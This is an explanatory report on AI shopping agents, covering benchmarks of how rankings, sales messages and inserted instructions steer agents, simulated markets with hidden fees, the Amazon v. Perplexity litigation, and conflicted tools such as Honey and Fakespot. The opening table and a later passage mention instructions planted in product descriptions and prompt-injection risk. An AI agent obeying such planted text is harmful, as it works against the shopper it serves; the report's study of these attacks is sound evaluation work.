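| Bansal and colleagues, descriptions | False claims and inserted instructions | Disregard suspicious text | Sonnet 4.5 almost unaffected |
| Bansal and colleagues, offers | Which business replies first | Wait and compare | First offers won 60% to 100% of the time |
| Allouah and colleagues | Position and badges | Judge products by their merits | All three models changed their choices |
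| Li and colleagues, large shop | Order, prominence and timing of true information | Search further and check the full price | GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 90% to 0% |

Developers can train a model to recognise suspicious text, such as a fake award or an instruction hidden in a product description, but a search ranking contains nothing false to detect. The agent can defend itself against a ranking only by opening more pages, waiting for more offers and calculating full prices. That would explain why the verification tool helped so much in CAVEAT. It would also mean that an agent built only to spot suspicious text leaves its user open to the most effective kind of steering.

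The effect of a sales message also depends on how clearly the agent's other evidence favours one product. In one DECEPTICON task, the user asked for the "best" of two air fryers that cost the same, so a pop-up could easily sway the choice. In CAVEAT, the best product won on every attribute the user had mentioned, and popularity messages alone barely changed the result. Sales talk should therefore have less influence when users describe more exactly what they want.

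### What an agent's questions reveal

A detailed description of the user has a drawback, because the agent's behaviour can reveal how much the user would pay. In *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026), one AI agent shopped for headphones by talking to another that acted as the seller. The buying agent received one of six customer profiles, from a graduate student on a tight budget to a serious audiophile. Each profile had a maximum price between $50 and $500, but the agent was never told it. A third AI then read the conversation and estimated that maximum.

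Across 360 conversations, the estimates rose by an average of $1.00 for every extra dollar in the assigned maximum. In another 360, the buying agent received only a dollar budget and an instruction to keep it secret, with no profile. The estimates rose by 21 cents per dollar in those conversations.

Alavi and Nozari attribute this to role coherence, which means that an agent acting faithfully for someone asks the questions that person would ask. In one conversation, the agent shopping for the student asked whether a $40 upgrade was worth it. An agent acting for an audiophile is more likely to ask about sound formats. Removing personal details from the transcripts before the third AI read them hardly helped, and the estimates still rose by 93 cents per dollar. Telling the agent to keep secrets can't solve this, because the agent never discloses a secret.

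The estimates were still off by $48 on average. The researchers decided what each imaginary customer would pay, but a real graduate student might be willing to spend $300 on headphones. The experiment therefore shows that a seller can recover the description the user gave, but not that it can find the user's true limit. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, played every part, so the estimates may reflect stereotypes that the seller and customers shared. The seller had instructions to be honest and didn't use the information to charge more. Human shoppers give similar clues to a shop assistant, but software could collect them from every customer and set prices accordingly.

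The researchers suggest passing requests through an intermediary that hides who is asking, rotating between profiles, or pooling many users' requests. All three would make the agent's service less personalised.

### Do the benchmarks measure what they claim to?

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it claims to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) argues that AI evaluation has neglected this standard. In *When Guardrails Look Effective*, Zhu and Chang (2026) use their own simulated market to show how easily such markets can fall short of it.

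In Zhu and Chang's simulation, AI buyers booked hotel rooms from AI sellers. Two marketplace rules stopped sellers from probing buyers' budgets and from forcing extras into the basic package. Across three model sizes, the rules appeared to raise the combined gains of buyers and sellers by 87, 35 and 29 units. But buyers under the rules could also choose extras one by one, while the others had to accept or reject a whole bundle. When both groups had the same kind of menu, the effects were +7, −14 and +24 units. Chance also affected the results. The four largest effects from single runs averaged 229 units, but they averaged 38 when the researchers ran those cases three more times.

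They propose four checks before anyone draws conclusions from a simulated market:

- sellers respond to the incentives they have been given
- the versions under comparison differ only in the rule being tested
- the effect is larger than the variation between repeated runs
- the results include gains and losses on both sides

Zhu and Chang audited only their own simulation, which used small models, so their results don't refute the other benchmarks. By their checks, CAVEAT's comparison between steered and unsteered shops is sound, because the catalogue and the request are identical, and it rests on 780 attempts per version. CAVEAT's harness results are weaker because they rest on far fewer attempts.

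CAVEAT models incentives less realistically. Its marketplaces promote products at random but never the best one, whereas a real marketplace promotes whatever earns it money, which will sometimes be what the buyer needs. The 61-point drop therefore measures the harm when the marketplace's interests conflict with the buyer's, not how often real purchases go wrong. But Li and colleagues left out fake reviews, false discounts and other deception, which could make real shops harder for agents.

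*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) reports a more artificial test, in which a simulated assistant chose which questions to ask a shopper. A mild commercial incentive had no effect, and harm appeared only when the assistant was explicitly told to leave out an attribute on which a rival product did well.

Tests on live websites would be more realistic, but their results would be harder to interpret. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out that a failure there may be caused by the agent or by the site, which might block the agent or not display the necessary information.

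CAVEAT also does not compare agents with people. Few people would look through 88 pages of laptops, so an agent that stops on the first page may be no worse than its user. DECEPTICON does make this comparison, and people did much better than agents, but it tested models from 2025. It is therefore still uncertain whether today's best agents are harder to manipulate than the people they shop for. The newest model in CAVEAT dates from July 2026, and newer ones have since replaced it. If the trend from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 continues, its successors will probably resist steering better. But a real marketplace could change its methods as agents improve, which the simulated ones did not do.

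## How sellers and platforms respond: simulations and court records

Sellers lose money when a shopping agent avoids a fee or ignores an advert, so they have a reason to respond. They can block agents, raise other prices or make fees harder to avoid. Some of these responses also affect shoppers who have no agent.

### When only some customers avoid a fee

Economists studied a similar problem long before shopping agents existed. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) models sellers that advertise a low price and make their money on extras that some customers overlook. The customers who pay for the extras subsidise those who know to avoid them and still get the low price.

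Suppose a car rental company needs $80 a day from each customer to break even. It advertises $70 and adds a $10 protection package with a pre-ticked box, which costs it nothing to provide. At first everyone pays for the package. Then a share s of renters get an assistant that unticks the box. The company now collects the $10 from only 1 − s of its customers, so to break even it has to advertise:

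daily rate = 80 − 10(1 − s)

Assisted renters pay only this rate. Unassisted renters pay $10 more, which comes to 80 + 10s.

| Share of renters with an assistant | Assisted renters pay | Unassisted renters pay |
|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | $80 |
| 10% | $71 | $81 |
| 50% | $75 | $85 |
| 90% | $79 | $89 |

The company takes $80 per customer on average in every row, so the assistants only move money from one group of customers to another. Early users gain the most. When nearly everyone has an assistant, the saving almost disappears, and the few people without one pay the highest price of all.

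A rival could advertise $80 with no extras, but in Gabaix and Laibson's model it would struggle to win customers. People who overlook the fee think $75 is cheaper, and if the rival points out the fee, they can untick the box and rent for $75.

Careful customers can also protect careless ones. If enough customers compare full prices and sellers can't tell which ones do, sellers may have to offer everyone a good deal. Armstrong and Vickers (2012) discuss both possibilities in *Consumer Protection and Contingent Charges*, using bank overdraft fees as a central example. The gift card experiment, in which an assistant made transparent pricing the more profitable choice, fits the more hopeful possibility.

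### A simulated car rental market

Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, simulated a car rental market to see which pattern shopping assistants might produce. AI models played the renters, the assistants and six competing companies. Each company advertised about $70 a day, although a rental cost it $80, and made up the difference with two fees in a twenty-clause contract. The first was a refuelling charge of up to $15, which only the renter could avoid, by taking the time to fill the tank. The second was a pre-ticked add-on of up to $12, which either the renter or the assistant could cancel online before a deadline that appeared deep in the contract.

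Half of the 200 renters received an assistant. In the main version, it could cancel the add-on itself after the renter approved its plan. A tenth of the renters never received an assistant, and the researchers used this group to measure the effect on people without assistants.

Each market ran for eight periods without assistants. The researchers then copied it and ran the copies for another 24 periods, varying whether there were assistants and whether companies could change their terms. The copies shared the same renters and random events, so the researchers could attribute differences between them to the assistants or to the companies' responses. The main results are averages over the last eight periods of thirty markets.

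When the companies' terms were fixed, an assistant saved its user $13.70 a day. When the companies could adapt, the saving fell by about a third, to $8.70. About $5.00 of that came from lower bills. The other $3.70 came from fewer renters ending the day without a car and paying $120 for taxis, which happened on 14.8% of days without assistants and 0.2% of days with them.

The assistants helped mainly with follow-through. In tests before the market opened, unassisted renters read a company's terms on 82.5% of days but cancelled the add-on in time on only 36% of rentals. An assistant that could only give advice raised the share cancelled in time to 93%, and one that could also cancel raised it to 97%.

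### What happened to renters without an assistant

Before running the full simulation, Huang and Xiao made a forecast with a simpler market. Its renters, assistants and companies followed fixed rules based on the behaviour measured in the earlier tests.

| Result after companies adapted | Forecast | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted renters' saving per day | $5.60 | $8.70 |
| Rise in the advertised daily rate | $9.60 | $4.40 |
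| Lost fee revenue that companies regained | 66% | 55% |
| Extra cost per day for unassisted renters | $3.60 | $0.40 |

The 95% confidence interval for unassisted renters runs from a saving of 60 cents to an extra cost of $1.30, on daily spending of about $100. The interval excludes the forecast extra cost of $3.60 but not a small one.

Unassisted renters faced higher daily rates, but they also paid fewer fees. Companies charged no fees in about a fifth of cases, and the share of rentals in which unassisted renters paid for the add-on was 30 percentage points lower. The worked example above assumed that the company would keep its fee and raise the daily rate to compensate, but when a company drops the fee, all renters stop paying it.

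The estimate changed a good deal as the researchers added markets. In the first ten, unassisted renters paid $1.71 more on average, with an interval that just excluded zero. In the next twenty, they paid 28 cents less. Before running the extra markets, Huang and Xiao had decided to pool all thirty, which guards against choosing the more convenient result. The paper reports results for the extra twenty, but its discussion of limitations describes those markets as still running.

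The companies' behaviour seemed to matter more than the assistants'. When the researchers changed only the AI model that played the companies, 87% of offers had no fees. In another test, they announced that a pricing tool would set the fees, and the share of fee-free offers rose from 19% to 89%. The assistants then saved their users about half as much over the 24 periods, partly because fewer fees were left to avoid. Small savings from an assistant can therefore mean that the market has become more honest.

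### Renters who read the fine print

The most serious limitation is that the simulated renters read terms far more often than people do. They read a company's terms on 82.5% of days, whereas Huang and Xiao cite field data in which between 0.1% and 1% of shoppers opened a licence agreement. The model failed the researchers' own test for realistic reading, and they went ahead under a fallback plan they had set out in advance.

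This probably made the companies more honest. A company could earn a "transparency badge" by listing both fees prominently and not obstructing cancellation. Renters treated the badge as worth about $6.50, and on average 5.6 of the six companies had one. Real companies have much less to gain from clear terms if hardly anyone reads them. In a version where AI companies faced simple renters who didn't read, half the companies obstructed cancellation, and unassisted renters paid an estimated $5.60 more. The interval for that estimate includes zero, but this version may be closer to how people behave.

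The $3.70 saved through completed bookings may not carry over to people either, because someone who needs a car for the day rarely forgets to book one. Prices were also still changing when the simulation ended, so the results describe an unsettled market.

Making cancellation harder could be very profitable. The success rate for renters with an assistant fell from 97% when they could cancel online to 13% when they could cancel only by phone. If 100 of these renters faced a $12 add-on, the company would collect $36 from the three who paid under online cancellation, compared with $1,044 from the 87 who paid under phone-only cancellation. An assistant that can make phone calls might do better, but a company could respond with longer queues or identity checks.

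### Cheaper search and more thorough search

Assistants can also change prices in markets without hidden fees. Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets*, model shoppers who pay a cost, in time or money, to check whether a product suits them. In its simplest form, the value of considering a seller is:

VQ − P − c/π

V is what a suitable product is worth to the shopper, P is its price and c is the cost of one check. π is the chance that the product passes the check, and Q is the chance that it then proves satisfactory. Suppose suitable headphones are worth $110 to a shopper and cost $80, with a Q of 90% and a π of 25%. If a check takes $5 worth of the shopper's time, the result is 99 − 80 − 20 = −$1, so looking isn't worthwhile. If an agent can do the check for 40 cents, the result is $17.40.

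Shoppers in the model also learn from earlier shoppers' results. After an unlucky run of failed checks, a good seller can look so unpromising that nobody considers it again. Easier checks make this less likely. Lucier and colleagues prove that when prices are fixed, making checks easier never leaves shoppers worse off in the long run. They prove a similar result when sellers choose their prices, but only if all the sellers that shoppers still consider are alike.

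More thorough checks can make shoppers worse off. If an agent asks only for wireless over-ear headphones, ten sellers may qualify and compete on price. If it also checks comfort with glasses, battery replacement and several other details, only two may qualify, and they have less reason to cut their prices. The shopper gets a better match, but the higher price may outweigh that benefit. Lucier and colleagues prove that this can happen, but they don't show that it usually does. In benchmarks, agents resist steering better when users specify exactly what they want, but those detailed requirements can also reduce competition and raise prices.

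Both studies suggest that agents can leave their users better off even after sellers change their prices. But the model gives every shopper the same cost of checking, so it can't show what happens to people without agents. It also leaves out manipulation and disloyal agents.

If a marketplace blocks the agent and the cost of a check rises from 40 cents back to $5, the fixed-price result implies that shoppers are no better off in the long run, and possibly worse off.

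### Amazon sues Perplexity

*Amazon v. Perplexity* is the main legal test of whether a marketplace can shut agents out. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find headphones on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the user's browser handled all communication with Amazon.

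Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Perplexity declined to label the Assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. According to Amazon's complaint, as described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon installed a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update to get around it.

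Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. It objected that Perplexity's Comet browser did not disclose when it was shopping for someone and that Perplexity refused to stop when asked.

On 9 March 2026, a district court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continues, and ordered Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained. The court reasoned that the Assistant had entered password-protected accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the ruling extended to AI agents the earlier principle that a platform can withdraw a third party's access even if the user consents.

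Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, suspended the ban just before it was due to take effect. Comet therefore kept its access during the appeal.

### The case for and against blocking

Amazon argues that a company that offers to buy from other businesses should identify itself and respect their decision about whether to take part. It compares agents to food delivery apps that take orders for restaurants and online travel agencies that sell airline tickets. Amazon also says that agents create security risks and worsen customers' shopping experience.

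Perplexity answers that an agent has the same permissions as its user, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*. On this view, the agent is more like a friend who helps the customer shop than like a delivery company. In its appeal, Perplexity argued that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with adverts (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon disputes that advertising is its main concern, according to the legal website FindLaw.

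Amazon has a large financial interest in who looks at its pages. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) puts its advertising revenue for the previous year at $68 billion, about a tenth of its total revenue. Amazon also runs its own agents. PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand* describes one called "Buy for Me", an experimental agent that makes purchases from other retailers. But Amazon has signalled that it may work with outside agents in future.

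The security argument can be valid even when there is a financial motive. An agent that can use someone's account may be vulnerable to prompt injection. A marketplace also has good reason to distinguish shopping agents from fraudsters' bots. But once an agent identifies itself, the marketplace can exclude it with a single rule. It could also show agents different prices or rankings.

### What the appeals court decided

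On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction because Amazon was unlikely to win under either hacking law. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges took "whoever" to mean a person or a company, and treated the Assistant as a tool. They concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers, because the user's browser, not Perplexity's servers, contacted Amazon.

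This distinguished the case from *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which a company's own systems had caused messages to appear on Facebook. The Assistant did more than the browser extension in *Meta v. BrandTotal*, which passively collected data that Meta had already sent to the user's computer. But neither toolmaker's servers communicated directly with the platform's.

The judges also worried about criminal liability, because people can be prosecuted as well as sued under the CFAA. If using an AI browser on a website whose owner objects counted as hacking, ordinary shoppers could be committing a crime. When a criminal law is ambiguous, courts prefer the reading that favours the accused.

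Amazon's evidence of harm did not persuade the court either. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not find a customer the best product or price, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*. The court considered this weak and abstract. Agents do often make poor purchases, as Visa's test and the benchmarks show, but most of that harm falls on the people who choose to use them. The court also wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

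The digital rights group EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the ruling. The group argues that large companies too often use the CFAA to bully small developers of useful tools.

### What the ruling left open

The court stated explicitly that it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". Its decision concerned a preliminary injunction, so it assessed Amazon's chances on the evidence so far instead of settling the case. It left several matters undecided:

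- whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, such as the law of contract
- whether Perplexity acted without authorisation, a question that arises only if it accessed Amazon's computers
- whether the answer would change for an agent that acts more independently or whose maker's servers contact the website directly

The court added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. That power could matter more than the ruling. Ropes & Gray point to hiQ Labs, which collected data from LinkedIn profiles. It won an important ruling under the CFAA in 2022, but a lower court then found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban on hiQ.

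Commenting on McCarthy's (2026) *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue Perplexity's users as well, since the court treated them as the ones who accessed the site. He sees a difficult choice, because enforcing every website's terms could make people liable for breaking rules they have never read, but websites need some legal power to keep out hostile traffic.

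### The new complaint and the blocking of Muse

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, and the court refused on 10 September. Within two weeks, Amazon had turned to contract law and to technical blocking.

*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity on 21 September. The complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers were doing. If Amazon can prove that those servers contacted Amazon's directly, it will weaken the factual basis of the August ruling. There appears to have been no decision on the amended complaint as of early December 2026.

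The evening before, Amazon had begun to block Muse, a personal AI agent Meta had launched on 8 September. Bishop (2026) first reported the block in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. Amazon had asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse, and Meta had declined. People who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a message that an unauthorised AI agent was breaking the store's conditions of use, "to which our customers have agreed".

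According to Constantin, Amazon objects that Meta never told it Muse would use the store and that the agent does not identify itself. Amazon also says that Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details, collects data from their accounts and bypasses the personalised parts of its shopping pages. At the launch, Meta had said that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods because it uses them from secure storage without reading them. These accounts are partly compatible, since a system can store a password without showing it to the AI model, and a marketplace may still object to another company holding it.

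Muse may also have less legal protection than Comet. It helped Perplexity that its Assistant worked through a browser on the user's own computer. TechSpot reports that Muse runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud. If that machine contacts Amazon directly, Meta can't rely on the same argument.

A court victory would not guarantee agents access to a platform. The Ninth Circuit decided that Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had broken two hacking laws, but it did not order Amazon to admit agents. Amazon can therefore keep trying to detect and block them. TechSpot reports that Amazon is also working to keep out agents from Google and OpenAI.

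### Is access the weak spot?

The simulation and the lawsuit both suggest that a capable agent is of little use if it can't act. In the simulation, an assistant interpreted the contract correctly but couldn't cancel it because cancellation was only possible by phone. Amazon's block likewise stops Muse, however well it chooses products.

But the simulation did not test the kind of obstruction Amazon uses. Its assistants could deal with every company, and the companies could not tell which renters had one. If they could, they might send assisted renters to the phone line and offer online cancellation to everyone else. The estimates of an $8.70 saving for users and a 40-cent cost for others therefore come from a market in which the dispute over whether agents must identify themselves had been settled in the agents' favour.

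The simulations and the court records are also not fully independent evidence, because Huang and Xiao based their simulated obstacles on documented practices, including lawsuits against buying agents. The court records show only how one very large marketplace behaves towards two agents. A small shop with no advertising business may welcome any agent that brings it a customer. Nobody has measured how much more Amazon's customers pay, or how much worse their purchases are, without help from an outside agent.

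Blocking could also delay benefits for people without agents, because sellers have little reason to drop hidden fees while few shoppers use an assistant.

A defender that only advises shoppers, and doesn't click for them, would be harder to exclude. In ten simulated markets, advice alone still saved renters about $8.10 a day after companies adapted. But those renters nearly always carried out a plan they had approved, whereas many people in the chatbot experiments still followed manipulative suggestions after a warning. The defender would also need to read the marketplace's pages, which it could do through the shopper's own browser. That arrangement helped Perplexity on appeal, although the marketplace's terms of service could still forbid it.

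## Case reports: shopping tools with conflicts of interest

A user-side defender costs money to run even when it is free to install, and whoever pays may have different interests from the shopper. Fakespot, PayPal's Honey, Avast and Adblock Plus all promised to help or protect their users, and each was funded differently. Their histories show who paid, how much of the arrangement users could see, and who noticed when something was wrong.

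### Fakespot's grades

According to Axios' *Mozilla buys startup that spots fake reviews* (2023), Saoud Khalifah started Fakespot in 2016 after buying a supplement on Amazon whose seller had rigged the reviews. Shoppers pasted in a product's link or installed a browser extension, and got a grade from A to F. The algorithm looked at the dates, wording and grammar of the reviews and at how often each reviewer had posted (Keefe, *Free tool to help detect 'fake' Amazon and TripAdvisor reviews*, 2018). According to Mozilla, which later owned the tool, an A or B meant the reviews were probably honest, a C meant a mixture, and a D or F meant they were probably fake or biased. Fakespot also recalculated the star rating from the reviews it trusted. The grade applied only to the reviews, so a bad product with honest reviews could get an A.

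All of this evidence came from pages that the marketplaces controlled. Keefe tried Fakespot on a "wearable blanket" with five stars on Amazon. Fakespot gave it an F and rated only 28% of the reviews reliable. The review it rated least authentic praised the fit, mentioned that there was no damage and called the blanket "worth every penny". Either a paid reviewer or a satisfied customer could have written that.

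Fakespot's overall figures were also hard to check. In 2019 it considered 34.65% of Amazon's reviews suspect, according to Morris (2019), in *Amazon Prime Day*. ReviewMeta, a rival checker, put the share of fakes at under 10%, and Amazon generally put it at under 1%. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, since one company may count a biased review from a real customer as fake while another does not. Khalifah told Morris that Fakespot could detect "all" fraudulent reviews, but no detector in the laboratory or field studies came close to doing so.

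### Was Fakespot accurate?

No independent researcher appears to have tested Fakespot on a large set of reviews known to be fake or honest. The harshest criticism came from companies whose reviews it graded. TripAdvisor told Keefe that its fraud investigators had tried Fakespot on reviews they knew to be real or fake and found it "extremely unreliable". According to GeekWire, Amazon said its own audit had found Fakespot's ratings wrong more than 80% of the time. Both companies had the data to run a good test, but they had a reason to discredit the tool.

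Amazon's figure is hard to interpret without knowing what Amazon counted as wrong. If Fakespot had been wrong about 80% of yes-or-no judgements, shoppers could have been right 80% of the time by believing the opposite. If Amazon counted only the bad grades, a fairly good detector could produce the same figure if few products had paid-for reviews. If 5% of products had them, for example, nearly four in five warnings from He, Hollenbeck and colleagues' network method would be wrong.

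*Saying Goodbye to Fakespot*, from Colonie Library, is the nearest thing to an outside comparison, but it covers only one product, a suspicious smartwatch priced under $20. A librarian ran the watch through several checkers. Fakespot and a newer tool, RateBud, both gave its reviews a D, while Null Fake, also newer, found no fake reviews and gave an A. The librarian preferred RateBud because it agreed with Fakespot, but agreement between two checkers doesn't prove that either is right. Accuracy figures for Fakespot on the websites of would-be successors deserve caution for the same reason, and because those companies are selling a replacement.

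### The iPhone app

On 3 June 2021, Fakespot launched a new iPhone app that displayed Amazon's mobile site with Fakespot's grades added. Shoppers could log in and buy through the app. In the earlier version, they had to share each product from Amazon's own site or app.

Amazon complained to Apple five days later. It said the app misled customers, harmed sellers and could put passwords and card numbers at risk, because it "wrapped" Amazon's site and injected code into it. Khalifah agreed that the app injected code to display its scores but denied any security risk. He also told CNBC that Fakespot collected some user data but didn't sell it to third parties, according to Engadget's *Amazon convinces Apple to remove review analyzer Fakespot from the App Store*. Apple removed the app in mid-July, after about 150,000 installations.

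Khalifah complained that Apple had given Fakespot no way to fix the problem. Apple answered that it had explained the necessary steps in June and contacted the company again weeks before the removal. Apple described the matter as an intellectual property dispute, so the removal doesn't show that the grades were wrong or the app unsafe. Tom's Guide's *Amazon just got Fakespot removed from the iPhone App Store* points to an Apple rule that requires an app to get permission from any service whose content it displays. Amazon could therefore block even an app that graded its reviews accurately.

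A phone app therefore needs the cooperation of both the marketplace and the app store. The 2026 appeals court ruling in favour of Perplexity's Comet browser would not have removed the need for Apple's cooperation, because it concerned hacking laws, not Apple's rules for its own store.

### Who paid for Fakespot

Fakespot raised about $10 million from investors but, in 2019, earned nothing from its consumer tool. Morris reports that it sold services to manufacturers, who wanted to know what genuine customers thought of their products. Amazon called such business models "inherently biased towards instilling distrust" in reviews. The criticism has some merit, since people have little reason to install a checker that finds few fakes. Selling to manufacturers creates the opposite temptation, to overlook fake reviews of their products, though Amazon did not accuse Fakespot of that.

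Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, bought Fakespot in 2023 for an undisclosed price and kept its 13 staff. It built Fakespot's grades into Firefox as an optional feature called Review Checker, which covered Amazon, Best Buy and Walmart. Firefox encrypted each request and sent it through another company's server, so Mozilla could learn that someone had looked at a product but not who it was.

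Review Checker later recommended other products, some of them paid adverts. According to Mozilla's *Shop online with more confidence using Firefox Review Checker*, an advertised product needed an A or B grade and at least 3.5 stars after Fakespot's adjustment. Mozilla labelled the adverts and, in a later version, let users switch them off. This arrangement is fairly open, but it still creates a conflict of interest, because generous grading makes more products eligible to advertise and shoppers can't tell when a grade is too generous.

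Despite the adverts, Mozilla closed Review Checker on 10 June 2025 and the rest of Fakespot on 1 July. Mozilla wrote in *Investing in what moves the internet forward* (2025) that the idea "didn't fit a model we could sustain", but gave no figures for Fakespot's costs or income. Fans had asked for a subscription version, according to the Colonie librarian. The blog OMG! Ubuntu (2025) mentions a report that the security company hCaptcha offered to buy Fakespot and run it without adverts or data collection, and that Mozilla ignored the offer.

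Mozilla's explanation gives no indication that fake reviewers had defeated the detector, but its users still lost their protection, and replacements were scarce. When the librarian looked for one, ReviewMeta couldn't find any of the products tried, another checker's site returned only errors, and many of the alternatives recommended in recent articles had already shut down.

### Honey and the last click

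Honey is a browser extension that looks for discount codes at checkout. PayPal bought it in 2020 for $4 billion. It is free for shoppers and earns money through affiliate marketing, in which a shop pays a commission to whoever sent it a customer.

Suppose a YouTuber reviews $80 headphones and links to a shop that pays a 5% commission. When a viewer clicks the link, the shop stores a small file, called a cookie, in the viewer's browser to identify the YouTuber. If the viewer buys the headphones, the YouTuber gets $4. Shops usually credit the last affiliate whose link or tool the buyer used.

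Content creators suing PayPal allege that Honey exploited this rule. *In Re PayPal Honey Browser Extension Litigation*, a page by their lawyers at Cohen Milstein, alleges that when the buyer clicked a button on Honey's pop-up, the extension replaced the YouTuber's cookie with its own. PayPal would then get the $4, even if Honey hadn't found a working code. The buyer would pay the same price either way and would have no reason to notice.

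The second allegation affects shoppers directly. *Orrick Secures Dismissal of Class Action Against PayPal Over Subsidiary’s Marketing Claims* (Black, 2026) reports that Honey advertised "the biggest savings", but that a lawsuit by British users alleges partner shops controlled which codes it offered. If a shop has a public code for 20% off the $80 headphones but allows Honey to offer only a 5% code, a shopper who trusts Honey and stops looking pays $76, when a quick search would have brought the price down to $64. Such a tool could leave shoppers worse off than if they had no tool.

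Both problems came to wide attention through a YouTuber called MegaLag, rather than through Honey's users or a regulator. MegaLag's investigation, published in December 2024, was based on hundreds of documents and messages between Honey and shops. PPC Land reports that Honey had sponsored about 5,000 videos on 1,000 YouTube channels, so many viewers had heard of it from creators, who now accuse it of taking their commissions. Amazon had warned its customers about Honey in early 2020, but that warning was about tracking, and Amazon had its own interest in how people shop.

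### Allegations, replies and rulings

PayPal disputes liability. The creators also allege that Honey followed the industry's rules more carefully when a tester seemed to be watching. PayPal blames this behaviour on code from before it bought Honey, and says the code affected under 0.1% of Honey's traffic and no longer has an effect.

The lawsuits have had mixed results, and no court had ruled by the summer of 2026 on whether the main allegations are true.

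| Who sued PayPal or Honey | Main complaint | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Content creators | Honey took their commissions | Dismissed in November 2025; amended claims allowed to proceed on 22 June 2026 |
| British users | Honey didn't find the "best" discounts | Dismissed for good on 15 June 2026; users appealed in July |
| Other consumers (*White v. PayPal*) | Honey misled them | PayPal failed to move the case to private arbitration in March 2026 |

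The creators lost at first because they had not established that their contracts with shops entitled them to the commissions, according to Bloomberg Government's *PayPal's Honey Sheds Influencers' Affiliate Link Hijacking Suit* (2025). Their amended complaint included contract terms. The judge allowed it to continue, deciding only that the allegations, if true, could support a legal claim. The Performance Marketing Association's *Key Takeaways from Honey Browser Lawsuit Dismissal* (2025), since updated, gives a tentative trial date of late 2027.

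The British users asked for the commissions that shops had paid Honey, but the judge found that they hadn't connected this money to their losses. A shopper who missed a better code lost the difference in price, which has little to do with the size of the commission. The judge also rejected their privacy claim, writing that "the very purpose of the extension plaintiffs downloaded was to track their browsing," according to MediaPost's *Honey Browser Extension Defeats Privacy Claim* (2026). The dismissal therefore doesn't establish that Honey found the best discounts.

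Affiliate networks acted sooner than the courts. In January 2026 Rakuten Advertising expelled Honey, cutting it off from about 2,000 retailers. Another network, Awin, suspended payments and confirmed that Honey had broken its policies. By May, Honey was back on Rakuten's network after adopting software designed to make it follow the rules. PPC Land (2026) points out that these networks earn money from the affiliates they police. Because the networks exist to settle who gets a commission, their checks do little to show whether shoppers get the best available code.

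The exposure still led users and partner shops to leave Honey. Its Chrome users fell from more than 20 million to 14 million by July 2025, and its partner shops fell from about 35,000 to just over 28,000, according to tracking data in a later MegaLag video. In 2025 Google also barred Chrome extensions from claiming a commission without giving the user some benefit, but it set no minimum, so extensions can comply at little expense. According to the video, Honey responded by offering cashback at nearly all its partner shops, mostly at rates between 0.1% and 1%, or 8 to 80 cents on $80 headphones.

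Other shopping extensions have faced accusations like those against Honey. Capital One settled a similar lawsuit by creators in September 2025 without admitting liability. In July 2026, Bloomberg reported allegations that Phia, a newer extension, had taken credit for sales it did not generate.

### Avast and the value of browsing data

Avast, a Czech company, sold antivirus software and offered browser extensions that warned people about dangerous websites. It promised to protect users from online tracking. In February 2024 the FTC alleged that Avast had used these products to collect detailed browsing records, which it sold through its subsidiary Jumpshot. More than 100 companies bought data between 2014 and 2020.

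Avast said it had removed identifying details, but according to the FTC, many of the records still included a unique number for each browser, along with the pages visited and the exact times. Such a record can identify someone without a name. For example, if it shows a visit to a shop's order page at 20:14, the shop can look up who placed an order at that time and link the customer to the rest of the browsing history.

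The FTC ordered Avast to pay $16.5 million and banned it from selling browsing data from its products for advertising. Avast disagreed with the allegations but settled, so no court tested the evidence at trial.

A tool that warns about dangerous websites needs to know which sites its user visits, and marketers will pay for the same information. Avast's users could see the warnings but could not see that its subsidiary Jumpshot was selling their data. Wladimir Palant, a software developer, examined what Avast's extensions sent to the company and published the results in October 2019. Motherboard and PCMag exposed Jumpshot's sales in January 2020. Avast closed the subsidiary within days, and the FTC issued its order four years later.

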